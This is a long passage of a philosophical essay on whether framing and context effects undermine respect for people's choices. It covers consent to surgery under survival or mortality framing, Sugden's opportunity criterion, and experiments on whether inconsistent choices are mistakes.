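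Philosophers have tested for this by looking at a preference's history, at how well it fits the person's other attitudes, or at whether it responds to reasons. Valdman places Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin among those who look at fit with other attitudes. For Frankfurt, a smoker who gives in to a craving he wishes did not move him is acting on a desire he doesn't identify with. Dworkin emphasises people's ability to reflect on their desires and accept them or try to change them.

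Such tests don't help much here, as Thomas's case shows. He approves of whichever decision his doctor's framing leads him to, so his wish to have the operation and his wish to refuse it would both pass Frankfurt's test. We therefore can't use that test to decide which wish to respect. A test of responsiveness to reasons might reject both, since Thomas would switch without learning anything new.

Almost every preference comes partly from outside influences, so anyone who judges a preference by its history has to say which influences disqualify it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses this in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). In one example, a woman offers a visitor an ornament because her family always punished her for wanting things for herself. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the visitor to take it, even though she truly prefers to give it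 away. In another, Holt never wanted children and has one only to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. Caring for the child changes what Holt notices and values about being a parent, and Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective. He distinguishes the two cases by how much room each process leaves people to make up their own minds.

By that standard, most context effects look harmless. A cafeteria customer, for example, can inspect everything on the counter in any layout. But then her preference for cake in one layout and her preference for fruit in another both count as her own.

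Valdman could reply that a preference this fragile is not autonomous, so the state has no duty to help her satisfy it. That is plausible as a claim about help. Michael Barilan, a physician at Tel Aviv University, holds that competent people's irrational choices entitle them only to be left alone, whereas lives disposed to autonomy also deserve active support. If he is right, a customer whose preference would flip has a weaker claim to a cake subsidy, but nobody may take the cake off her tray. Her right to keep the cake must rest on something other than the quality of her preference.

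### Authority over one's own affairs

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg offered one basis for respecting people's choices. As Grill explains in *Respect for what?* (2015), Feinberg appealed to our sense that our choices are ours to make. On this view, other people may not accept or reject our choices based on their own judgement, even their judgement of what we prefer.

Groll distinguishes two ways in which a person's will can be decisive. Suppose Bob's doctor counts his wish as one consideration among others. She decides not to operate because he doesn't want her to, but she would have operated if the expected benefits had been slightly larger. Groll calls Bob's will substantively decisive here. It would be structurally decisive if she treated the decision as his to make, so that his answer replaced her weighing of what is good for him. Groll argues that doctors owe competent patients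 this second kind of deference, and that a doctor can disrespect such a patient even while doing what he asks. An incompetent patient's wishes still count, but only as considerations for the doctor to weigh.

A person can have this authority before forming a preference. In another of Groll's cases, Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who has never considered whether he would want such help. She doesn't act against his will, since he has no will on the matter, but Groll thinks she treats him paternalistically. If so, the fact that someone would form a preference only when asked is no reason to skip asking.

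On the authority account, context-dependence leaves the right to decide mostly intact. A homeowner who would have picked green paint under different lighting in the shop still gets to choose the colour of her door. To take the decision from her, others would have to show that she is incompetent, or that her choice is not really an exercise of her authority. Feinberg's protection does not extend to "substantially nonvoluntary" choices, such as those that stem from coercion, drugs or ignorance. If every choice affected by framing counted as substantially nonvoluntary, he would protect very few everyday choices.

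The basis of this authority remains disputed. Groll himself finds problems with the authority account and moves to one based on people's sound judgement, an account that context effects would presumably threaten more. In a later essay, *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), he discusses Fatima, who ignores her doctors' warnings that loud concerts may destroy her hearing. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) attributes to Groll the view that a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for his own good, and argues that this is the wrong right to appeal to. It does seem too broad, since a friend can buy Fatima a present purely for her own good without wronging her. A narrower right to decide matters such as whether to go to a concert is enough to explain why a friend would wrong her by hiding her car keys that night.

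### The choice, the preference or the will

Even if we accept that a decision is Fatima's, we still have to know what would count as her decision. Grill thinks a person's will shows in more than one way, and that we owe respect to both people's choices and their preferences.

Grill uses two lunch examples to argue for respecting choices. If he takes the left of two identical hummus wraps and a colleague swaps it for the other, the colleague treats him disrespectfully, even though he had no preference between them. If he is a vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap by mistake, his colleague has good reason to intervene, but just replacing the wrap on his tray would still be somewhat disrespectful. To argue for respecting preferences, he imagines lending a jacket to a hiker who likes trendy jackets even when they are impractical. A windproof jacket would be better for her, and she has made no choice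 because she thinks the decision is the lender's. Grill thinks her preference still gives the lender some reason to offer the trendy one.

Grill gives extra weight to what he calls true preferences, the preferences a person already has that could all be satisfied together, given the facts. If two preferences conflict, the less intense one is excluded, and intensity depends on what the person would sacrifice. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. He prefers crossing to turning back, but he has a much stronger preference for staying alive, so a stranger can respect his preferences by seizing him. The interference with his choice still counts against seizing him, and Grill offers no general formula for weighing it against respect for his preferences. He accepts some uncomfortable results, such as that a doctor has some reason to give blood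 to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, if the refusal depends on an expectation of eternal life on earth that Grill takes to be false.

The method works less well when a preference depends on context, because what people would sacrifice depends on context too. Suppose the student in the mug experiment values the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser, and both valuations count as her actual preferences. At a price of *P* dollars, the seller's preference for the mug has an intensity of 7.12 − *P*, and the chooser's preference for the money has an intensity of *P* − 3.12. The two are equal when *P* is 5.12. Grill's rule keeps the preference for the mug below that price and the preference for the money above it. Because that price is the midpoint of the two valuations, the rule counts the two frames equally, and nothing about the student explains why it should.

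Her choice does not have this problem, because she made it in one context and gave one answer, just as Grill took one of the two wraps. When a person's preferences conflict, her choice may be the only thing left for others to respect. That is reassuring when the choice is about a mug, but harder to accept when she is consenting to surgery.

### Ninety per cent survival, ten per cent mortality

A patient consents to an operation after hearing that it has a 90% survival rate. She would have refused if she had heard that it has a 10% mortality rate. Such effects can be large. In *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, Yeo cites an experiment with two hypothetical cancer treatments, surgery and radiation, in which 18% of people accepted one of the treatments when they read survival figures and 47% accepted it when they read mortality figures.

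Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, finds a paradox here. Consent makes an operation permissible by waiving a right. The patient seems both to have waived the right, because she consented under an adequate description, and to have kept it, because she would refuse under another adequate description. We can't resolve this by going by her answer to the fuller description, because both give the same information. Hanna also doubts that we can simply go by what she said, since he finds it hard to believe that permission to operate depends on "something as trivial as how the question is asked." He concludes that consent that framing could change is invalid and, more tentatively, that consent may have no moral force of its own.

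In *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013), Shlomo Cohen concedes that nudges can improperly exploit people's weaknesses, but defends doctors' use of them in many circumstances. Chwang's *Consent's Been Framed* (2015) reports two of Cohen's arguments. The first is that informed consent is meant to prevent coercion and deception, and a doctor who quotes an accurate survival rate neither coerces nor deceives the patient. The second is that the patient actually prefers the operation, while her refusal is only hypothetical. Chwang answers that a drunk person's consent to sex can be invalid without coercion or deception, and that a patient who hasn't heard about the risks also gives actual but uninformed consent.

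Chwang thinks that framing undermines consent wherever ignorance does. Someone can validly agree to buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are injured, and the agreement is also valid if the shop says that 90% of riders are satisfied instead of that 10% are dissatisfied. Standards for consent are stricter in medicine because more is usually at stake and because doctors know so much more than patients. A doctor who must remedy a patient's ignorance should therefore try to remove framing effects as well.

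The obvious remedy is to give both figures, but Chwang doubts that this is enough, because patients may cling to whichever comes first. The evidence is mixed. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a survey of doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva, who judged most accurately when given survival, mortality and relative risk figures together. In another experiment, *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, leaned towards surgery more than those who saw only mortality figures. A pie chart might avoid the language of gain and loss, but Chwang points out that someone could be swayed by which slice is red.

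Chwang would instead explain framing effects to patients, or ask them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which removed framing effects in one study. The aim is for the patient to give the same answer however the choice is framed. If a good-faith effort fails, he leaves open whether her consent is valid, just as people disagree about whether consent is valid when patients misunderstand what they have been told. He also considers a patient who would consent in every frame if told to think like a scientist, and refuse in every frame if told to think like an insurance agent. He knows of no evidence that this happens, and would respond by explaining that effect too. But if her desires don't settle whether to consent, there may be no stable answer.

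A person's choice may be valid even if they would have chosen differently under another framing. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that being prone to reverse a choice is enough to invalidate it. Samuel Director agrees in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024) and imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have ordered the steak special if he had mentioned that instead. People accept jobs, dates and invitations because of their mood or somebody's cologne, and their consent still counts.

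The authority account explains why the waiter is wrong. The customer's order is an act, and a disposition to order something else doesn't cancel it. A disposition to refuse matters when it shows that a person didn't know what she was agreeing to. On the authority account, the patient's disposition to refuse doesn't have the same standing as her actual consent, so Hanna's paradox doesn't arise.

However, patients may not hear the two frames as equivalent. Yeo draws on David Mandel's experiments with a version of the disease problem. When Mandel described a programme's outcome only as a number of deaths or survivors, 64% of participants said they had read the number as a minimum, and 30% as exact. When he added the word "exactly", 73% chose consistently and the framing effect disappeared. Other researchers have failed to replicate that result, and participants may have picked the reading that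 made their earlier choices look sensible. But if a patient takes "90 survive" to mean "at least 90 survive", the doctor has misled her about the most important number in the conversation. Yeo's remedy is easy to apply, since the doctor can say "exactly" or give both figures.

### Decisions that are still open

Even a patient who understands the figures perfectly may have no settled preference. *Nudges and hard choices* (Raskoff, 2022) considers people who prefer one option in some respects and another in others, and haven't decided how to trade these off. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher would choose medicine if a doctor's salary rose by 1%, but many people would still be undecided after such a small improvement.

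Raskoff argues that a person in this position exercises a special kind of autonomy by deciding how much each value will count for her, and so what kind of person to be. In her example, an academic adviser registers a student for pre-medical courses, gives her leaflets about medical schools, and tells her she can always opt out and study philosophy. The student may drift into medicine without deciding what she wants. Raskoff thinks it is worse if the student comes to prefer being a doctor because that is now her life, since the adviser has then settled her preferences for her. A restaurant that steers customers between oatmeal and pancakes in the same way is not doing anything very objectionable, because little depends on breakfast.

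This reverses a common defence of nudges. Seriously ill patients were more likely to choose whichever type of care, comfort-oriented or life-extending, was the default on their forms. None changed their choices after learning about the manipulation. Some bioethicists infer that such patients have no strong preferences for a nudge to override, so clinicians may steer them towards what is best for them. Raskoff replies that these patients are the ones who still have something to decide.

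Raskoff acknowledges in a short summary for an Oxford ethics blog that she does not say how anyone can settle such a preference rationally. Thomas's settled preference could still depend on the order in which he reflected. This matters less on an authority account, because he needs to be the one who decides, even if he doesn't reach the one correct weighting. Whether he is the one who decides depends partly on what his doctor is doing.

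### Who chooses the words

The standard objection, also made in the cafeteria example, is that a doctor can't avoid influencing her patient. Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, concludes that we should ask only how best to nudge. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* goes further, arguing that if every available frame manipulates the patient, the wrong of manipulation is the same whichever frame the doctor uses, so she should use the one that is best for him.

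Scott Gelfand's *The Meta-Nudge* argues that many supposedly unavoidable nudges in the consent process can be avoided. Even when some framing is unavoidable, a doctor does not have to choose the frame for the answer it will produce. Suppose that of 100 patients, 40 would consent under either wording, 20 would refuse under either, and 40 would consent if told the survival rate but refuse if told the mortality rate. If a printer's error randomly sends half the patients one wording and half the other, about 60 consent. If a doctor instead picks the wording to get the answer she wants, 80 consent when she favours the operation and 40 when she opposes it. The doctor's opinion then determines the answers of the 40 patients who are swayed by the wording.

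An accidental influence and a deliberate one can thus lead a patient to the same choice, for the same conscious reasons and with the same effect on her health. Someone who respects preferences only as evidence of welfare has no reason to treat the two choices differently. But a doctor who asks for consent after deciding what the answer should be and arranging to get it doesn't treat the patient's will as structurally decisive, in Groll's terms.

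Admittedly, those 40 patients are hardly better off if a printer's error decides for them than if an expert does, but the expert can give them her opinion openly. A patient who hears "I think you should have this operation" can ask why, or discount the advice because surgeons like to operate, but she can't do either if the recommendation is hidden in which percentage the expert shows her.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* tests its argument on a case from the philosopher Robert Noggle. On a subway car so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into each other, Jones deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door to make him late for an interview. According to the paper, Jones should have bumped people harmlessly or to their benefit, so the case is an objection only to nudging people into harm. But suppose Jones bumps a stranger out at the stop nearest a gym because the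 exercise would do him good. The stranger may well benefit, but he still has a complaint, because it was up to him to decide where to get off.

None of this voids the patient's consent. If she knows what the operation involves and agrees to it, a surgeon who had no part in the wording may rely on her answer, even though the doctor who chose the wording may have wronged her. Threats are different because they give a patient a reason to sign that has nothing to do with whether he wants the operation, whereas a survival rate, even one quoted selectively, is about the operation itself. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a patient signs because his family threatened to cut him off if he didn't, and a surgeon who knows this does wrong by operating, even though the surgeon threatened nobody.

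The fact that an influence is accidental is also only a limited excuse. A doctor who has read about framing effects and still quotes survival rates out of habit is no longer influencing her patients unknowingly, and Chwang argues that at least someone on a medical team ought to know about these effects. Her duties to patients depend on the stakes and on how easily they could correct for the wording themselves. For a serious operation, she should make sure that they understand the numbers as she means them, give the mortality rates as well, and allow them time if they are undecided. She should not choose a frame to obtain a particular answer, except perhaps in the narrow circumstances Yeo allows, where the frame would prevent great harm or greatly enhance the patient's autonomy, it would work reasonably well, and no equally effective and more honest option is available. A café owner deciding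 which cake to put in front has much weaker duties to customers.

It is disputed whether the doctor must also tell patients that she is steering them. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* holds that respect for consent would require this only if secrecy turned out to damage trust. The paper cites interviews with 21 consumers, who mostly approved of well-meant nudges towards healthy behaviour, though some said they would not like to discover that someone had led them to a decision without their knowledge. Interviews with so few people show little about patients in general, and people who approve of nudges towards healthier snacks may not approve of them in decisions about surgery. In any case, a patient may be wronged before she learns that her doctor steered her, just as Ernest may have been wronged before he discovered who was paying his debts.

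## Respecting opportunities instead of preferences

A cafeteria customer may have the right to decide what she eats and still find only one dish on the counter. That right explains why nobody may take the food off her tray, but not how many dishes she should have to choose from. Sugden starts from the question of how many options people should have. He thinks they have reason to want more, even if they expect to choose among them inconsistently.

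### Advice for citizens

Much of the debate about nudges concerns what someone in charge, such as a cafeteria director or a regulator, ought to do. Sugden declines to give that kind of advice. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, quotes his reply to people who ask what he would do about the diets of very obese fellow citizens. If he were sitting near such a person in a roadside restaurant, he would do nothing, because a stranger's breakfast is none of his business. If the question is what he would do with power over everyone's diet, he answers, "I am not a benevolent autocrat, nor the adviser to one."

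He writes instead as a contractarian, looking for arrangements that each citizen could accept from her own point of view. So he needs a measure of each person's interests that she herself would recognise. Economists have traditionally used her preferences, provided they are coherent and survive reflection. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, doubts that people always have such preferences. When experimenters give someone the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, she answers differently about 25% of the time.

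People with unstable preferences may still have a stable wish to be able to act on them. In Sugden's example, he goes into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and passes a cabinet of chilled, sweet drinks. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, and he can't tell whether the thirst or the dislike is stronger. He buys one, but he would not have if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is fragile, but when he thinks it over he is still glad to live in an economy where he can satisfy such preferences as they arise. That judgement can serve as a measure of his interests even though his preference for the drink can't.

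In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this with choosing a pension at age 30. You can want a larger pension without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, nursing care or finding homes for stray dogs. A financial adviser can tell you that the larger pension is to your advantage without taking any view of what matters in your life.

Sugden's ideal is a responsible person, who treats all her past and future choices as her own, whether or not they are consistent. This doesn't commit her to acting on whims. As Sugden explains in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, she leaves future decisions to her future self, who may deliberate carefully or act on tastes she has cultivated in the meantime.

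### Ranking menus

The opportunity criterion ranks sets of options, not the options themselves. If *A* and *B* are two sets that a person might have to choose from, then

*B* ⊂ *A* implies that *A* is better for her than *B*.

In words, *A* is better if it contains everything in *B* and at least one more thing. The formula does not include her preferences.

A customer who picks cake on some days and fruit on others is better off with a counter that offers both than with one that offers only cake or only fruit, and nobody has to find out which she really prefers. Withdrawing either snack makes her worse off by this standard, even if the director withdraws the cake for the sake of her health. But the criterion doesn't help the director decide which snack to put in front, because she can choose either one in both layouts. It also gives Thomas no grounds for complaint against his doctor, because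 he is free to accept or refuse the operation whichever frame she uses.

### Buying at £11 and selling at £9

Sugden tests his idea on a case in which inconsistency leaves someone worse off by every standard he has. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. When he is unhappy, he likes risk and would rather have the ticket than £11. When he is happy, he would rather have £9 than the ticket. At each stage, he is equally likely to be happy or unhappy. If he starts out unhappy, he buys the ticket, and there is a 50% chance that he will be happy at the next stage and sell it at a £2 loss.

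Joe might seem better off if somebody removed one of his options. In Sugden's figures, not buying is worth 0 to Joe in either mood, and buying and then selling is worth −1. Buying and keeping the ticket is worth 2 by the standards of his unhappy mood and −2 by those of his happy mood. The expected values, given that he starts out unhappy, are as follows.

| What Joe may do | Value by his unhappy standards | Value by his happy standards |
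|---|---|---|
| Buy, and sell back if he likes | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Buy, but not sell back | 2 | −2 |
| Not buy | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the standards he has when unhappy, he does best if he can't sell, and by those he has when happy, he does best if he can't buy. Full freedom doesn't come first under any weighted average of the two columns.

Sugden thinks these calculations go wrong by looking for a Joe with one fixed set of preferences. In his view, the continuing Joe is whoever is choosing at each moment. Joe bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell. He can admit that he lost £2 and still regard both decisions as his own.

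Sugden makes this precise by saying that one outcome dominates another if the person would rank it at least as high in every mood. One menu dominates another if, for every outcome on the second, the first has an outcome that dominates it. The same test, applied to menus instead of outcomes, compares menus of menus, which represent choices made in sequence. In Joe's case, *x* is never buying, *y* is losing £2, and *z* is keeping the ticket. In a single choice, adding *y* to *x* is worthless, because Joe would always rather have *x*. But once he has bought the ticket, *x* is no longer available, and {*y*, *z*} is better than {*z*} because he might want to sell. So {{*x*}, {*y*, *z*}}, which is full freedom, is better than {{*x*}, {*z*}}, which is better than {{*x*}}.

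The argument shows that Joe can coherently value the freedom to lose £2, but not that he must. A public standard needs wide agreement, and Sugden's evidence for such agreement is mainly his own considered judgement and economists' long attachment to consumer sovereignty.

### Menus that only overlap

If one cafeteria offers cake and fruit and another offers fruit and oatcakes, the criterion can't rank them, because neither menu contains the other. Thoma points out that Sugden's book has no other method for such cases. Such cases are common, because most reforms take something away. A ban on inefficient appliances, for example, removes an option even if better appliances then appear in the shops. Crettez (2023), in *On Sugden’s normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, tries to fill the gap by accepting a reform if people can stick to their original choices under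 it and have a rich set of opportunities. Sugden has since extended a related criterion to compare how much opportunity different economic regimes provide.

Sugden's earlier dominance rule goes further than containment. If the customer would take cake over oatcakes in every context, then a menu of cake and fruit dominates a menu of oatcakes and fruit. But like Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the rule relies on comparisons that hold in every context, and Sugden had objected to giving those comparisons special authority. He also seems to rank overlapping menus informally. The economist Christian Schubert would put opportunities to learn new preferences first. In reply, Sugden asks whether you would rather do your weekly shopping at a well-stocked supermarket or at a shop selling a few exotic products you have never tried. We naturally choose the supermarket because we have a fair idea of what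 we will want, even though neither shop's stock contains the other's.

### Options that burden or tempt

More options can also be a nuisance. In a well-known experiment, shoppers who could taste 24 jams at a supermarket stall bought jam less often than those who could taste six. Sugden replies that later research did not replicate the result, and that it is hard to reconcile with the success of Amazon and Wal-Mart. His reply is fair for jam, but according to Collins, he accepts that long lists of pension and insurance plans lead to poorer choices, because people have no prior preferences among the plans and get little help navigating them. A longer list of those plans is an advantage only if someone also makes it easy to navigate.

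Temptation is a different complaint, because a tempted person understands her options. Thaler and Sunstein describe a traveller at O'Hare Airport who heads for a stand selling fruit and yoghurt until the smell from a cinnamon-bun stall changes her mind. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden compares this with a story of his own. He plans to spend Saturday cleaning his patio, but wakes to sunshine and goes to the seaside for crab sandwiches. The café has plenty of crab because the owner saw the forecast and expected people to come on impulse. Both businesses serve what customers want when they arrive rather than what they had planned, and few of us would want the café owner to have held Sugden to his plan.

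So abandoning a plan need not be a failure. The two businesses still differ, because the café owner prepared for a change of mind caused by the weather, whereas the bun stall caused one itself. Sugden calls the smell "just a nudge" and thinks anyone who objects to it must be treating the traveller's plan as her true preference. But people can object to being steered without believing that the plan was her true preference, just as a patient can object to a doctor who picks the wording to get the answer the doctor wants.

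### Wanting to be bound

Some people want to restrict their own future choices, such as gamblers who lock themselves out of their betting accounts. Sugden's formal theory gives no value to the opportunity to do this, which is hard to accept in the gamblers' case. In his reply to Schubert, Sugden accepts that some people would choose constraints, for example to resist addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them. But he insists that they are exceptions, and thinks it is far more common for people to choose inconsistently without wanting to be constrained.

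He also narrows the question to what the law should do. Firms in a market will sell a gambler a lock on her betting account if she wants one, but they will also sell her a way round it when she changes her mind. The lock may therefore work only if the law forbids some transactions that she and a bookmaker would both willingly make. Whether the law should do so depends on which of her wishes counts. The ideal of the responsible person doesn't settle this, because her decision to lock the account is as much her own as her decision to bet. Sugden suggests treating an impulse that she disowns as if it belonged to somebody else. We would then need to know which impulses she disowns, and her answer may depend on whether we ask her at home or at the racecourse.

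### Sellers and unstable preferences

A dealer could sell Joe the ticket for £11 when he is unhappy and buy it back for £9 when he is happy, making £2 each time. Sugden answers that competition would limit Joe's losses. If a rival dealer sells at £10.50 and buys at £9.50, Joe loses only £1 each time, and further rivals can narrow the gap between the two prices until it just covers their costs.

Sugden and Ben McQuillin work this out in a model in which each consumer starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else, and can consume them over two periods. In the first period, consumers care mostly about money and expect this to continue, but in the second they care mostly about wine. Without traders, wine costs a third of a unit of money in the first period and three units in the second, and everyone consumes half a unit of each good in each period.

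If we add traders who foresee the change and compete with one another, the price of wine settles at one in both periods. Each consumer sells half a unit of wine early and buys it back later at the same price. In each period he consumes three quarters of a unit of the good he cares about more at the time and a quarter of a unit of the other. The traders make no profit. Sugden and McQuillin prove more generally that, in competitive equilibrium, consumers collectively have every opportunity for feasible voluntary exchange that they want to use.

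The proof assumes a single price that everyone can trade at, but real sellers often obscure their prices. Sugden would regulate some of these practices. Collins lists measures such as requiring shops to give the price of a printer together with its cartridges, and cooling-off periods for offers that expire quickly. Sugden would also consider calorie counts on menus, though he wouldn't count them as a failure if customers kept ordering the same food. These measures help people see and keep their options, but they do little about a seller whose prices are clear and whose display makes customers want things they otherwise wouldn't buy.

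### Does the criticism of rivals lead here?

Sugden adopted the opportunity criterion partly because he thinks attempts to recover people's true preferences fail. Thoma accepts much of that criticism but says it leaves his proposal "under-motivated". She thinks economists can still compare options by how well they serve people's desires, and don't have to compare menus instead.

Sugden replies that what matters to a person may depend on context as much as her choice of snack does, and he cites a maxim of Kahneman's that sums up the focusing illusion. This is a good objection to giving Joe's desires precise weights, since health may matter more to him in front of the mirror than in the cafeteria. It is less convincing about the direction of his desires, because there is probably no setting in which he wants his lunch to be blander or more expensive for its own sake. Thoma can keep the comparisons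 that depend only on direction, and Sugden needs a few of them himself, including the one that puts *x* above *y* for the lottery player.

Thoma therefore seems right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the criticism. The case for the criterion depends more on the claim that economists should advise citizens about the options they would want to have. That is an attractive way to think about markets and laws, but it is little help to a physician with an unconscious patient, because the patient needs someone to choose a treatment and doesn't benefit from having more options.

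### The view from manywhere

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev agree with Sugden that theorists should not decide what is best for other people. But they think a person might object to some of his own inconsistencies if he knew about them. Their example is a man whose regular restaurant serves delicious, oversized desserts that make him sleepy in the afternoon. Whether he orders one depends on his mood, what his colleagues order and how close the desserts are to his table.

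Lecouteux and Mitrouchev distinguish three standpoints from which to judge the man's choice. Sugden takes the first-person standpoint, or "view from somewhere", and accepts the man's judgement in his present context. Economists who take the third-person standpoint, the "view from nowhere", try to work out what he would choose if no context influenced him. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev doubt that anyone can do this, because the dessert always has to be placed somewhere, and its position is part of the context. They prefer a second-person standpoint, the "view from manywhere", in which the man considers how he would see the choice in several contexts and then decides for himself.

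The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the idea of a second-person standpoint. If you are standing on someone's foot, her pain is a reason for anybody to want it to stop, but she also has a claim against you in particular. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev apply this idea to one person at different times. The man at lunch can demand that his later self not spoil the meal, and the man at his desk in the afternoon can demand that his earlier self not ruin his work. If he considers both claims at lunch and then orders the dessert, he has no legitimate complaint against his earlier self at three o'clock.

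Their criterion of self-determination uses two sets. *M* contains the properties that influence a person's choice, and *K* contains those he knows about, so *M* \ *K* contains the influences he is unaware of. One situation is better than another if

*M* \ *K* ⊂ *M*′ \ *K*′,

where the primes mark the worse situation. At the dessert buffet, position was the only influence the customer didn't know about. A notice explaining that people tend to take whatever is in front would empty the set. The theorist no longer has to decide which influences are relevant to the value of a dessert, which was the weak point in defining context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev accept a striking consequence: they would rather someone smoked or overate while fully aware of why than lived healthily without knowing why.

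Like Sugden's, their criterion can't rank sets that merely overlap. They give the example of two campaigns against obesity, one about the addictive power of sugar and the other about marketing, and suggest giving priority to whichever influence has the stronger effect on people who don't know about it. They don't discuss the problem of a canteen that forces everyone to eat the same dish. It leaves no choice to influence, so *M* \ *K* is empty and the criterion ranks no canteen above it. The criterion therefore has to work alongside Sugden's, which it is meant to extend. The two can conflict, because a new dessert in a cleverly designed display adds both an option and an unnoticed influence.

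### Whether knowing makes a difference

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want behavioural economists to explain their findings to the people they study, not just to officials who might use them for nudges. They favour teaching people about health, money and risk. They also suggest that someone facing a particular decision look at it in more than one frame, such as considering the disease problem in terms of both lives saved and deaths. They say "manywhere" rather than "everywhere" because they don't ask anyone to consider every possible frame. As a model, they cite an experiment by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, who gave people the same retirement investment choices in different frames, let them revise their answers, and asked those who did whether they had made a mistake or changed what they wanted.

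People sometimes change their choices when they see a conflict. In a study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also cite, participants endorsed standard rules of consistent choice about 85% of the time. When people who had broken a rule revised their answers, nearly 79% of the revisions made their choices consistent with it. By contrast, the seriously ill patients whose forms had steered them towards one kind of care kept their choices after learning about the default.

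The difference may lie in what each group learned. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could see that their own answers conflicted with a rule they had endorsed. The patients had made only one choice, and learning that defaults influence people didn't tell them what they would have chosen on another form. They may have stood by their choices because they agreed with them, or because the default had already shaped what they wanted. The self-determination criterion counts them as better off either way, since it requires them to be aware of the influence, not to change their minds.

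Telling Thomas that wording affects patients would meet the criterion but might not help him much. He would learn more by working through the decision in both of the doctor's frames. If he still reached a different answer in each, he would have to decide how much weight to give each answer. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev deliberately leave that to him.

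## Are context effects mistakes, responses to information, or unsettled questions?

Whether Thomas accepts the operation depends on which dangers his doctor stresses. He may have made a mistake that he would correct if he noticed it. He may have learned something from her wording, since a doctor who dwells on the danger of refusing seems to be recommending the operation. Or he may not have decided how much the benefits and risks matter to him. If he made a mistake, respecting him means helping him correct it. If he is drawing inferences from her wording, she should make sure they are accurate. If he is undecided, she should let him settle the question himself.

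### Showing people their own inconsistencies

To find out whether inconsistent choices are mistakes, some economists have asked the people who made them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, with six rules of consistent choice. Under one rule, someone who picks a lottery from a set of three should also pick it when one of the others is removed. Under another, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants could let each rule make a later choice for them, possibly for real money, or make that choice themselves. They also saw the opposite of each rule. For example, the opposite of the second rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C instead of A. Participants accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites only about 10% of the time.

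Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that earlier research had found likely to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and let them drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing.

| What participants did about a conflict | Real rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
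|---|---|---|
| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Did something else | 3% | 11% |

Most revisions favoured the real rules, but people changed their choices to fit these rules in 47% of conflicts, and some may only have been complying. Participants also changed their choices to fit the opposite rules 20% of the time, although hardly anyone has a good reason to obey those. If the pressure to comply was equally strong for the real rules, it could account for 20 of the 47 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because few people accepted an opposite rule and those who did may have been paying less attention.

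An online version with 500 participants gives less support to the idea that people were correcting mistakes. It tested the independence rule, under which someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A when both are mixed in the same way with a third lottery. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule just as often. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. We would expect the reverse if people were revising because they understood the rule better.

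Allais's gambles lead people to break the independence rule, which Savage decided to obey after reflecting on the gambles. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people went on breaking the rule even after hearing Savage's arguments. It also reanalyses Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data one rule at a time. People were clearly more willing to change their choices for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases, the rule about removing an option and the rule about A, B and C. Some of the other rules had too few conflicts to tell, with only seven or eight involving the opposite rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine then repeated the experiment online with 451 people for the rule about removing an option, and confirmed the original findings with smaller effects.

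Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same investments in several ways. For instance, an investment might appear once as a gamble in two stages and once as a single gamble with the odds already multiplied out. If a student's answers to two versions conflicted, the researchers showed the two side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither, and was not asked to endorse any rules.

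Of these students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Over the two visits, their inconsistencies between versions fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and they gave circular rankings much less often. But their later choices still sometimes depended on whether they had first turned down a safe investment, about as often at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%). They may have thought that what they had given up was relevant. Risky choices became slightly more common after the revisions, but a statistical model showed no clear change in the students' attitudes to risk.

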